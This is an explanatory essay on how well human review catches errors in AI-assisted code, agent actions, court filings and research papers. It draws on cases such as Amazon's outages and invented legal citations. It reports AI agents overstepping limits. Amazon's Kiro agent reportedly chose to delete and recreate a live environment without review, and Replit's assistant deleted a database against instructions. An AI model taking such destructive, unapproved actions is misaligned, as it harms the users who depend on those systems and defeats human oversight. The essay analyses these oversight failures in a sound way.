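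Programmers call such accumulated problems technical debt, because a quick solution saves effort now but creates extra work later. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) checked whether the debt introduced by 302,600 AI-written commits in 6,299 GitHub repositories remained in the latest version. It concludes that AI coding tools create hidden maintenance work. Most of this debt probably harms nobody directly, but it makes each later change harder to review, so reviewers may miss a larger share of serious errors.

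Security flaws can survive in released code for years. Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that exposed passwords and keys in servers' memory, was released in March 2012 and became public in April 2014. Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging library, lasted from 2013 to 2021. These cases show that years of use by many organisations can fail to expose a serious flaw, but they are among the best known, so they don't show how long a typical flaw lasts.

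Attackers also make rare software errors more dangerous. Road users mostly trigger a car's faults by chance, so a fault that requires an unusual combination of events causes harm only as often as that combination occurs. But an attacker looks for the unusual input that triggers a software flaw and can then use it repeatedly on every computer that runs the program. A flaw that ordinary users would trigger once in a billion requests may therefore cause far more damage than its failure rate in tests or normal use suggests.

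These dangers apply mainly to what Karpathy calls production software. If that software handles passwords or payments, being able to review it before release is much less reassuring, because reviewers who are not looking for security flaws find few of them.

Driving and programming are also less separate than the comparison implies, because people write and maintain the software that drives the car. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, an engineer who advised NHTSA on safety, argues that automation moves human error from the end of the chain of events to the beginning, "to the coding of the AI itself". She considers these errors far harder to mitigate because they are latent. Her examples include a Pony.ai car that hit a sign in 2021, a TuSimple truck that hit a concrete barrier in 2022 and a Cruise robotaxi that ran into the back of a bus in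 2023.

Cruise traced the bus crash to a faulty model that predicted where the rear of the articulated bus would be from the dimensions of an ordinary bus. The car's lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, had located the bus correctly, but the model rejected that data. Cummings uses "coding" broadly here, since part of such an error may lie in what a model has learned from data and not in a line that a reviewer could read. But the error existed before the journey, when engineers still had time to find it. Waymo's school-bus fault also began in a software release. If a program controls a car, an error in it can therefore be as dangerous as a driver's mistake.

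## Amazon's outages and AI agents that act without review

AI agents can draft code for people to review, but they can also act directly on live systems, for example by deleting a database, changing a server's settings or emailing a customer. If nobody has to approve an action first, it takes effect at once, and later review can't prevent the harm. In the break-even formula, the user then saves the cost of review but bears the full cost, L, of every error.

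### The December 2025 interruption

In mid-December 2025, some customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, could not use Cost Explorer, a tool that shows what they spend on AWS. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to the system. Kiro concluded that it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the computing resources and settings on which Cost Explorer ran.

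Two checks might have stopped the deletion. By default, Kiro asks its user for authorisation before taking any action. AWS also normally requires a second person to approve an engineer's changes to a live system. Employees told the Financial Times that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. In this case, the engineers did not need a second person's approval. One senior employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve the problem "without intervention", and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

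Amazon denies that AI caused the interruption. In its public reply, Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a role with misconfigured access controls, and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. According to The Decoder, the region was one of two in mainland China, and Amazon called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence". The engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which the company described as a problem of access control, not AI autonomy.

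The two sides also disagree about an earlier incident. Employees told the Financial Times that it involved Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. Amazon told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the earlier one did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon's two statements are compatible if the earlier event happened elsewhere in the company, but Amazon has not explained it publicly.

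In both accounts of the December event, someone had too much access and no second person approved the change. Amazon is right that a human engineer with the same access could have deleted the environment, but that does not show that one would have. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no error rates for work done with or without them. Even if an agent errs no more often per change than an engineer, it will cause more incidents if it makes more changes and nobody checks them.

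After the interruption, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. This fits Amazon's explanation, because review would catch a person's mistake as well as an agent's. To illustrate the value of such a rule with invented figures, suppose a successful change is worth $100 and a bad one costs $50,000. An approver spends $20 of time on each change, catches 90% of the bad ones, and spends another $30 dealing with each one caught. The agent would then break even if it failed on one change in 64, compared with about one in 500 without approval. Approval would be worth its cost for any agent that failed more than once in about 2,250 changes.

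### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The worst lasted about six hours and left shoppers unable to check out, see prices or open their account pages. Amazon attributed it to a faulty "software code deployment".

Dave Treadwell, the executive responsible for the site's infrastructure, examined the outages at a weekly technology meeting. Fortune, citing CNBC and the Financial Times, reports that an internal document for the meeting originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone deleted the reference beforehand. Roytburg writes that the trend went back to the third quarter of 2025. In his note to staff, Treadwell acknowledged that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for generative AI.

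Amazon disputes that AI-written code brought down the site. It said the outages were unrelated, that only one involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed its own systems for letting the engineer's error spread further than it should have. It also pointed out that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

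If Amazon's description is accurate, the wiki case differs from the December one because an engineer carried out the AI tool's advice and could have checked it first. The engineer did not catch the error. Having a person between an AI system and a live service provides little protection if that person has no reason to doubt the advice or no quick way to verify it.

The number of incidents is weak evidence about whether AI made outages more likely. Amazon had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, so some incidents would involve AI tools even if the tools caused none. To estimate the added risk, we would need the number of changes made with and without AI, and the number of failures in each group. Other events at the company could also have contributed. Roytburg notes that Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026,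 though nobody has shown that the cuts caused an outage.

#### The reported sign-off rule

According to the Financial Times report *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Treadwell's briefing note said that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted changes. Fortune repeated the report and described the requirement as one of several additional guardrails. Such a rule would add a check before AI-assisted work reached the live site, and senior engineers' time would limit how much of that work Amazon could release.

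Amazon said it was "false" that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. But NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" across critical engineering systems. Treadwell described the measures as temporary and said they would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail site.

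The accounts might be compatible, because a rule that covered every change to critical systems would also cover AI-assisted changes without singling out AI users. The briefing note might also have restated an existing rule or described one that Amazon never adopted. The public evidence does not show which of these happened, so the sign-off rule is best treated as disputed.

### How often agents take actions that people cannot undo

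The Amazon cases show what can go wrong but not how often agents act without review. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some evidence from late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which customers' software uses to access its Claude models. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as running code or sending a message.

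About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The word "appeared" matters because Claude assigned the labels. For each tool call, it read the context, including the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, and judged whether a person was involved. It also scored each call's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, using its general judgement instead of fixed criteria for each level. Deploying bug fixes to live web applications, for example, averaged 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy. Claude could also answer that it had too little context to decide.

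Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from reading the customers' data, so they checked the labels against internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always correct when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found a human where there was none, so the researchers treat their figures for human involvement as upper bounds. But a customer may have people check an agent's work later, where Claude cannot see it. The sample also includes tests and simulations, so some apparent actions may have had no real effect.

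Reversibility is especially hard to judge from a single call. A command to delete a file looks the same whether or not a backup exists. Small labelling errors also matter a lot for a category this rare. If Claude had wrongly marked 0.4% of all calls as irreversible, half of the reported 0.8% would be mistakes. Claude could also have missed irreversible actions whose consequences weren't clear from the context.

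#### What 0.8% means over 1,000 actions

An agent that takes 1,000 actions at the average rate will take

1,000 × 0.008 = 8

irreversible ones. If each action independently has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one in n actions is 1 − 0.992ⁿ. It passes 50% at 87 actions and reaches 99.97% at 1,000. A long-running agent is therefore almost certain to do something that nobody can undo, even though more than 99% of its actions are reversible.

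Real agents differ greatly from this average. An agent that answers customers' emails may take irreversible actions all day, while one that edits code in an isolated copy of a program may take none. An irreversible action is usually harmless if it is correct. If 1% of irreversible actions were wrong, the average agent would make one irreversible mistake in every 12,500 actions.

The three percentages do not show how many irreversible actions went ahead without a human. If human involvement were equally common for all types of action, about two of the eight would have had no human involved. The number would be lower if developers require approval mainly for the most important actions, as they may. Anthropic did not report the actual number, although it is the figure most relevant to error tolerance.

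The average also depends on how Anthropic drew the sample. It sampled individual calls, so an agent that makes hundreds of small edits to a program counts for more than one that completes its job with a single payment. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. The share of irreversible actions could be quite different if the sample weighted every deployment equally, or once agents are more common in finance and medicine.

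#### Approving actions and interrupting them

Human involvement falls as tasks become more complex. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, and 67% on the most complex. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

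This resembles the way drivers relax as self-driving software improves, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it next stops.) Anthropic draws the more favourable conclusion that these users have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary, and it advises against rules requiring a human to approve every action.

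Monitoring works well while an agent is still writing a program, because the user can stop the agent and discard the draft. It helps much less once the agent has sent an email. A higher interruption rate among experienced users is also weak evidence that they catch a larger share of errors, since they may give the agent harder tasks on which it makes more mistakes. In almost a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, but Anthropic did not measure how many errors users missed.

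Agents also stop on their own to ask questions, much as a robotaxi can stop and request help. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Stopping prevents an error only if the agent recognises that it is about to make one.

### Whether more capable agents are more dependable

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, examined that ability along with other aspects of dependable behaviour. The paper, first released in February 2026, uses "reliability" in a special sense. It treats accuracy, the share of tasks an agent completes correctly, as a measure of capability, and divides reliability into four other dimensions:

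| Dimension | What it measures | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have similar results, steps and costs | Ran each task five times |
| Robustness | Whether performance survives changed conditions | Reworded instructions, altered data formats and made tools fail with 20% probability |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success | Asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
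| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how serious the violations are | Had another AI model examine its actions |

The current version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers tested them on 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. In the τ-bench tasks, agents could issue refunds and change bookings. The researchers left out 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.

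Their measure of consistent outcomes separates two agents that accuracy alone would rank as equal. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p̂ of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is

(2p̂ − 1)².

An agent that always completes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest has an accuracy of 60% and an average score of 1. An agent that succeeds in three out of five attempts at every task has the same accuracy but an average score of only 0.04. A company could give the first agent only the tasks it always completes, but it could not do this with the second, which might fail any task on the next attempt.

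Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Even the newest models produced inconsistent outcomes, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Most agents handled failing tools well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

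The agents' estimates of their average success rate improved, especially in the Claude models, but on GAIA the agents did not get better at distinguishing the tasks they had completed correctly from those they had failed. This is a serious weakness for a company that wants an agent to act alone when confident and ask for help otherwise. If an agent reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them, its average is right, but its reports don't help a reviewer decide which work to check.

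The overall score leaves out safety, which the researchers report separately because an average can hide rare disasters. Safety improved: the newest models broke far fewer of the τ-bench rules, and most of their violations were not severe. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds. So the small gain in overall reliability does not mean newer agents were nearly as likely as older ones to cause harm.

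The tests are also too small to measure rare disasters. Each model attempted 26 tasks five times under normal conditions, for a total of 130 runs. Even if the runs were independent, a model that caused no severe harm in any of them could still have a true severe-harm rate as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. For comparison, the paper cites US aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

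Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone. This depends on what the failures cost. If each success is worth $100 and nobody reviews the work, the agent breaks even when the average failure costs $900. It could reasonably sort incoming messages into folders, where a mistake takes seconds to fix, but it should not be allowed to delete live databases. Replit's coding assistant deleted one in 2025 despite instructions not to.

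### Keeping work reviewable

In 2026, AI agents under test also reached outside computer systems before anyone had reviewed their actions. A reviewer can prevent harm only if some time passes between an agent's output and its effect. If the error gets through anyway, the damage depends on whether someone can undo the effect. Work can have either of these protections without the other:

| Action | Before it takes effect | Afterwards |
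|---|---|---|
| Submitting code for review | Colleagues can read and test it | Engineers can usually restore the old version |
| Drafting an email for approval | A person can correct it | Nobody can reliably recall it |
| Deleting a live system that has a backup | Nobody has time to check | Engineers can restore it after an interruption |
| Sending an email without approval | Nobody has time to check | Nobody can reliably recall it |

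Undoing an action rarely removes all of its cost. If an error does c dollars of damage an hour, people take n hours to notice it and r hours to repair it, and F is the damage that no repair can reverse, then

L = c(n + r) + F.

In the December interruption, n + r was reportedly 13 hours, but c was probably low because Cost Explorer only displays spending. The retail outage in March lasted less than half as long but probably cost much more, because it stopped people from buying things. For a leaked password, F may be most of the cost. An action can therefore need approval beforehand even if it is technically reversible.

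Developers can often add a delay where none exists. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. The same model can draft a database change for an engineer to run, or run it without approval. A system can also hold deleted data for a week before erasing it, which gives people time to notice a mistake without having to approve every deletion.

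Approval takes little time if people reserve it for the few actions that need it. If each check takes 30 seconds, a person needs more than eight hours to approve all 1,000 of an agent's actions, but only four minutes to approve the eight that are irreversible. This supports Anthropic's advice against requiring approval for every action, provided that the software can identify the irreversible ones.

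Given the results on GAIA, the agent's own confidence is a poor guide to which actions need a person's approval. It is safer to choose them by their consequences and enforce the choice through permissions, so that the agent cannot send a payment or delete live data until a person agrees, however confident it is. Those permissions also have to be set correctly, and Amazon says the December safeguards failed because they were not.

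## Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and anyone can look up a citation before a judge relies on it. After someone drafts a filing, a lawyer signs it and vouches for its accuracy, the opposing side looks for weaknesses in it, and a judge reads it before ruling. If reviewers reliably catch errors in prose, they should catch a citation to a decision that doesn't exist.

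The best-known failure is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented, according to Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the claimant's lawyers submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The programmer Willison (2025) recalled hoping at the time that the publicity would "inoculate" other lawyers against the mistake.

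### Counting the cases that somebody caught

The publicity did not stop the mistakes. Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. He also includes, at his discretion, some decisions that discuss suspected but unconfirmed AI use. He leaves out allegations that no court accepted and fake citations unrelated to AI. The database had 99 cases in May 2025, according to *AI ‘hallucinations’ are a growing problem for the legal profession* (Hiltzik, 2025). It had 1,455 a year later and 2,334 by November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

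The growth in cases may have ended. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models. If that is right, the models have improved more than the counts suggest, because more lawyers use AI each year. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

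Some of the decline probably comes from delay in finding cases. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. If the second quarter's cases were evenly spread, about 1,630 of the decisions now listed were issued before 17 May. The database held only 1,455 on that date, so Charlotin would have found about one in nine of the 1,630 afterwards. If the third quarter's count is missing the same share, the full figure would be about 420, close to the second quarter's.

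The database also cannot show how often review fails. "I can only cover cases where people got caught," Charlotin told Hiltzik. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, gives three reasons the count is too low: many invented citations probably go unnoticed, judges do not mention all of those they notice, and most rulings come from state trial courts, whose decisions are hard to find online. A falling count could therefore mean fewer errors or fewer being caught. Charlotin doubts that there are "that many cases, all things considered", though he sells a citation checker based on the database and so has no commercial reason to play the problem down.

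Most of the known cases involve people without a lawyer. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) puts their share at 60% in the United States, citing an analysis by LawDistrict. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) covers 100 confirmed, suspected and disputed incidents, and provisionally attributes 64% to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers. People who represent themselves have no lawyer to sign the filing, so the opposing side may be the first competent reader to check it.

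### Six months in a murder case

In *Payne v. State*, a prosecutor, a defence lawyer and a trial judge all missed invented citations. Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence for murder in Georgia, asked for a new trial. The prosecutor used AI to draft briefs opposing the request and a proposed order for the judge to sign, and did not verify the citations. The judge refused the new trial on 12 September 2025, in an order the prosecutor had largely written.

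According to Law&Crime's *Appeal of murder conviction thrown into turmoil over citations to 'nonexistent cases'*, the prosecutor's draft had 37 pages and the judge's signed order had 33, but both contained the same number of citations. Payne's lawyer did not notice the invented citations either. He apologised to the state's Supreme Court and admitted that he sometimes doesn't read every case his opponent cites.

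The Supreme Court caught the error while reviewing the order. At the hearing on 18 March 2026, the Chief Justice said that at least five of the cited cases did not exist and at least five more did not support the point the order cited them for. By then, the order had stood for 187 days. The prosecutor first said she did not believe the citations had been in her draft. Nine days later, she admitted using AI and identified 12 more bad citations in her trial briefs. She also withdrew nine authorities from her brief to the Supreme Court.

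On 5 May, the court cancelled the order and told the trial judge to issue a new one that neither side's lawyers had drafted. The court suspended the prosecutor from practising before it for six months, required her to complete 12 hours of extra training and admonished her office, but did not fine her. In *Payne v. State*, Justice Land (2026) wrote that the affair had "sidetracked" the court from Payne's appeal and taken significant time and resources. Payne was still waiting for a valid ruling on her request, although the new order could reach the same result.

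The legal system could tolerate this error because the court could still cancel the order after six months, whereas a driver often has only seconds to correct a car. But Payne spent those months in prison under an order that nobody had properly checked.

Other clients have been harmed more directly. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, the plaintiffs' lawyers filed more than 20 fake citations and quotations. The judge fined the lead lawyer $15,500, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), and permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims. Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026) reported another $94,704 in costs and legal fees. A local lawyer had to pay 15% of that sum because he had not meaningfully participated in the case. The ABA Journal reported that the judge held one plaintiff partly responsible,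 after the defendants said she had probably used the AI herself.

### Invented cases in other judges' orders

Invented citations had reached a judge's order before Payne's case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025) described a Georgia divorce case in which the trial judge had apparently signed an order drafted by a lawyer, and noted that judges in many state courts commonly rely on lawyers to write such orders. In June 2026, a Georgia appeals court found that another lawyer-drafted order relied on at least one invented case, according to EDRM's *Trial Court’s Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (2026).

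AALRR's *A Plaintiff, a Defendant and a Judge Walk Into an AI Trap* describes *Torres v. Munoz*, a California dispute over a dog in which the losing side helped spread fabricated citations. Torres's own lawyer drafted the order denying his request for custody and visits, and repeated the citations in it. A court commissioner signed the order. On appeal, Munoz's lawyer cited one of the invented decisions again. When the judges asked her for an official copy, she admitted that the decision did not exist.

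She explained that she had assumed citations in the court's record "had already been vetted" (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The judge's signature had made the invented citations look more trustworthy, though no one had checked them. The appeal court imposed a $5,000 sanction and warned judges to verify authorities before signing orders, according to the Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations*.

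On 22 October 2026, an appeal court cancelled a federal judge's injunction against a Mississippi law on diversity programmes and moved the case to another judge. The first judge's orders had cited fabricated parties and quotations and a nonexistent case (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*).

### Why lawyers skip a check that takes minutes

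A lawyer can look up one citation quickly, but a brief may contain dozens, and the lawyer has to look up the real ones to find any fake ones. Suppose a brief has 30 citations and the lawyer's time costs $300 an hour. Looking them all up at two minutes each would take an hour and cost $300. Reading each decision for half an hour would take 15 hours and cost $4,500.

Whether this is worthwhile for the lawyer depends on the penalty and on the chance of incurring it. Let K be the cost of checking, L the penalty, and q the chance that an unchecked brief contains an error that somebody else then catches. If the check always works, it saves the lawyer money when

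q > K / L.

Two Oregon cases give a range for L. In *Williams v. Honl*, lawyers had to pay $8,044 for the time their opponent spent answering a brief that contained six fake citations, according to Mealey's *Oregon Panel Awards $8,044 In Attorney Fees For Responding To Fake Cites* (2026). In *Couvrette*, the fine, costs and fees came to $110,204.

| Check on 30 citations | Cost | Worthwhile at a loss of $8,044 if q is above | Worthwhile at a loss of $110,204 if q is above |
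|---|---|---|---|
| Look up each one | $300 | 3.7% | 0.27% |
| Read each decision | $4,500 | 56% | 4.1% |

A lawyer who uses a general chatbot for research should usually look up the citations, but the lawyer pays the penalty only if someone notices an invented case. Suppose one unchecked brief in ten contains an invented case and other people catch a fifth of those. Then q is 2%, and a lawyer who expects the smaller penalty would save money by not checking. The opponent and the court bear much of the remaining harm. OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026) quotes a ruling in which the justices wrote that the time they spend dealing with fabricated arguments "comes at the expense of other cases".

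Invented citations also give readers little reason for suspicion. Charlotin told AFP that legal citations always follow the same format, so a language model can easily produce one for a case that does not exist. No lawyer knows every past decision, so an unfamiliar case name is not a warning sign. Deadlines make it more tempting to trust a polished draft, and a long run of correct answers can make lawyers less attentive, as it does drivers supervising self-driving software.

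Lawyers may file false quotations even after a warning. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft of a brief. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented. He fined the lawyer $1,000 but granted part of the motion, so the errors did not lose the client the whole argument.

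### Misreadings are harder to catch

A misread case is harder to catch than an invented one because the case exists, and anyone who looks it up will find the right name, court and date. A reviewer has to read the decision and compare it with the argument, and lawyers can reasonably disagree about what a decision means. People also misread cases without AI. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Chief justice presses Clayton prosecutor about citing cases that don’t exist* (2026), Payne's lawyer called quotes taken out of context "human errors", unlike invented ones.

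LawDistrict classified 3,609 errors in US cases. Fabricated citations made up 53%, misrepresentations of real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. The count includes only errors that somebody caught, and it is much easier to prove that a case doesn't exist than that a real one was misrepresented. Misrepresentations therefore probably make up more than a quarter of the errors that AI introduces into filings.

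Software can make it almost effortless to check whether a cited case exists. The Free Law Project, a US non-profit, offers free tools that compare AI's legal work with real court records. Hicks, writing for the project, describes mistakes ranging from fake cases to arguments that "quietly hurt the client". A lookup tool will not find a weak argument based on a real case. As such tools spread, there should be fewer errors overall, but those that remain will be harder to catch. A lawyer who sees that every citation exists may also be less inclined to read the decisions.

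### Reviewable work and reviewed work

The catch rate d can be split into two parts:

d = a × c.

Here a is the share of errors that somebody checks for, and c is the share of those that the check finds. Work is reviewable if c is high, but it is reviewed only if a is high too. For invented citations c is close to 1, because a careful lookup nearly always shows whether a citation is real, so almost every one that gets through is one that nobody checked. In code review c can be much lower, as it was for the password in the Java experiment.

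Adding reviewers helps only if they check independently. If four people each look up a citation half the time, regardless of what the others do, an invented one gets past all of them one time in 16. If three of them assume that the first has checked, an invented citation gets through half the time. *Withers v. Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees in Mississippi, was close to the second situation. Lawyers on both sides filed invented cases, and two local lawyers signed the filings without reading them. The judge fined the four between $1,000 and $3,500 each and removed them from the case, according to *Judicial Notice (06.14.26)* (Lat, 2026). Lat writes that opposing counsel report most such errors to the court, but lawyers who have not checked their own citations may not check the other side's either.

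Formal review can fail in the same way. England's Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) cited two nonexistent cases while opposing an appeal against extradition. Rowe reports in *CPS caught citing ‘non-existent’ cases after lawyer uses AI, judge says* that a reviewing lawyer responsible for the document did not properly check it. A junior barrister then copied the cases into a second document, and nobody noticed they were fake when the court considered whether to allow the appeal, according to Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026). The error came to light before the hearing and did not affect the judgment. The CPS then checked 78 other cases linked to the same lawyer and found no similar problems.

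That November, UA.News' *CPS prosecutor cited non-existent precedent in High Court* reported a second incident, in which a senior prosecutor had cited a nonexistent ruling that probably came from an AI summary of search results. CPS policy already required people to review AI output.

Some courts now require more than a lawyer's signature on a filing. Judges in Cherokee County, Georgia, require lawyers to disclose AI use in their motions, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers when tools used in court* (2026). In nearby Fulton County, one judge's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (2026) covers proposed orders as well as briefs. Such rules may remind lawyers to check their citations, but a lawyer who signs filings without reading them can be just as careless with a certification. A court could check for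 itself that the cases exist by running every filing through a lookup tool, though someone would still have to read the cases to know whether they support the argument.

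## Errors in AI-assisted research papers and proofs

Journals and conferences normally ask a few specialists to review a paper before deciding whether to publish it. These peer reviewers have hours to find a mistake, whereas a driver would have to notice a self-driving car's mistake within seconds. After publication, anyone can criticise the paper or repeat the work. Research can therefore tolerate many errors in drafts, as long as these checks find them before other people rely on the results.

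### Errors planted in medical papers

Schroter and colleagues (2008) tested how many mistakes reviewers find by adding nine major and five minor errors to three reports of randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* says that the BMJ, a British medical journal, asked 607 of its reviewers to take part, and that they did not see the original authors' names. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that they found an average of between 2.6 and 3.0 of the nine major errors.

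That is a catch rate of about 30%, compared with about half in the code-review experiments. If three reviewers each have a 30% chance of finding a particular error, all three will miss it about 34% of the time (0.7³), or more often if they tend to overlook the same errors. The catch rate could be higher than 30% for a paper with only one serious error, because a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws has enough to reject a paper and may stop looking.

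In several experiments with planted errors, no reviewer found every error and some found none, according to *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing*. Training doesn't seem to help much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training on the quality of their reports, though the estimate was imprecise. Reviewers spent just under two hours on a manuscript in the one trial that recorded their time.

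A more specific task may help reviewers. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, newcomers to reviewing trials used an online checklist to assess 119 real manuscripts, with one newcomer per manuscript. They correctly judged 6.4 of nine aspects of the reporting on average, compared with 5.0 for the journals' usual reviewers. The checklist covers whether a paper fully describes its methods and reports the outcome the study was meant to measure, so a bad experiment can still meet its criteria if it is reported completely.

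### Invented references in accepted papers

Invented references show that reviewers miss easy errors as well as hard ones. GPTZero, which sells a citation checker, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list 100 invented citations in 51 or 53 papers (they give both numbers), about 1% of those scanned. At least three reviewers had read each paper. Some invented citations had authors called "John Doe and Jane Smith" or "Firstname Lastname".

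GPTZero sells a citation checker, so it has a commercial interest in finding many invented references, and its definition includes real papers cited with altered titles or authors. One team whose paper was listed replied that they had meant to cite a real article and that a mistake had occurred in generating the reference. But researchers who don't sell a checker have found similar problems. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one invented reference, half of them from the most recent conference.

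*GhostCite* (2026) found untraceable references in 486 of 56,381 conference papers, or 0.9%, after a month of checking 2,530 suspicious citations by hand. Its sample starts in 2020, before ChatGPT, so AI may not have caused all of them. Software flags many references that turn out to be real or merely careless, so they need to be checked by hand. In computing education research, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed only 30 of 464 candidates as invented, in 14 papers.

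These counts cover only papers that had already passed review, so we can't tell from them what share of invented references reviewers catch. References, like the cases cited in court filings, are easy to look up, but people often don't. A false reference rarely changes a paper's result, but it suggests that neither the authors nor the reviewers checked that part of the work. If the authors also used AI to choose data or interpret an experiment, mistakes there would be much harder to find.

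### Two AI papers that the original researchers rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes by giving AI agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. The agents could not look up the answers, and the people who had spent months on each question could judge the results. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing for experiments.

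They did all the engineering, reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. The original authors rejected both papers. On NeurIPS's six-point scale, one scored 2 ("reject") and the other 1 ("strong reject").

The paper that scored 1 was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The task was to design an alarm that goes off when new data make the model less accurate. The agent tried a few warning signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent also proposed an alarm based only on the model's outputs, which Nguyen recognised as other researchers' work. The alarm's score for telling harmful changes from harmless ones fell from 0.76 on artificial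 data to 0.60 on real data, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

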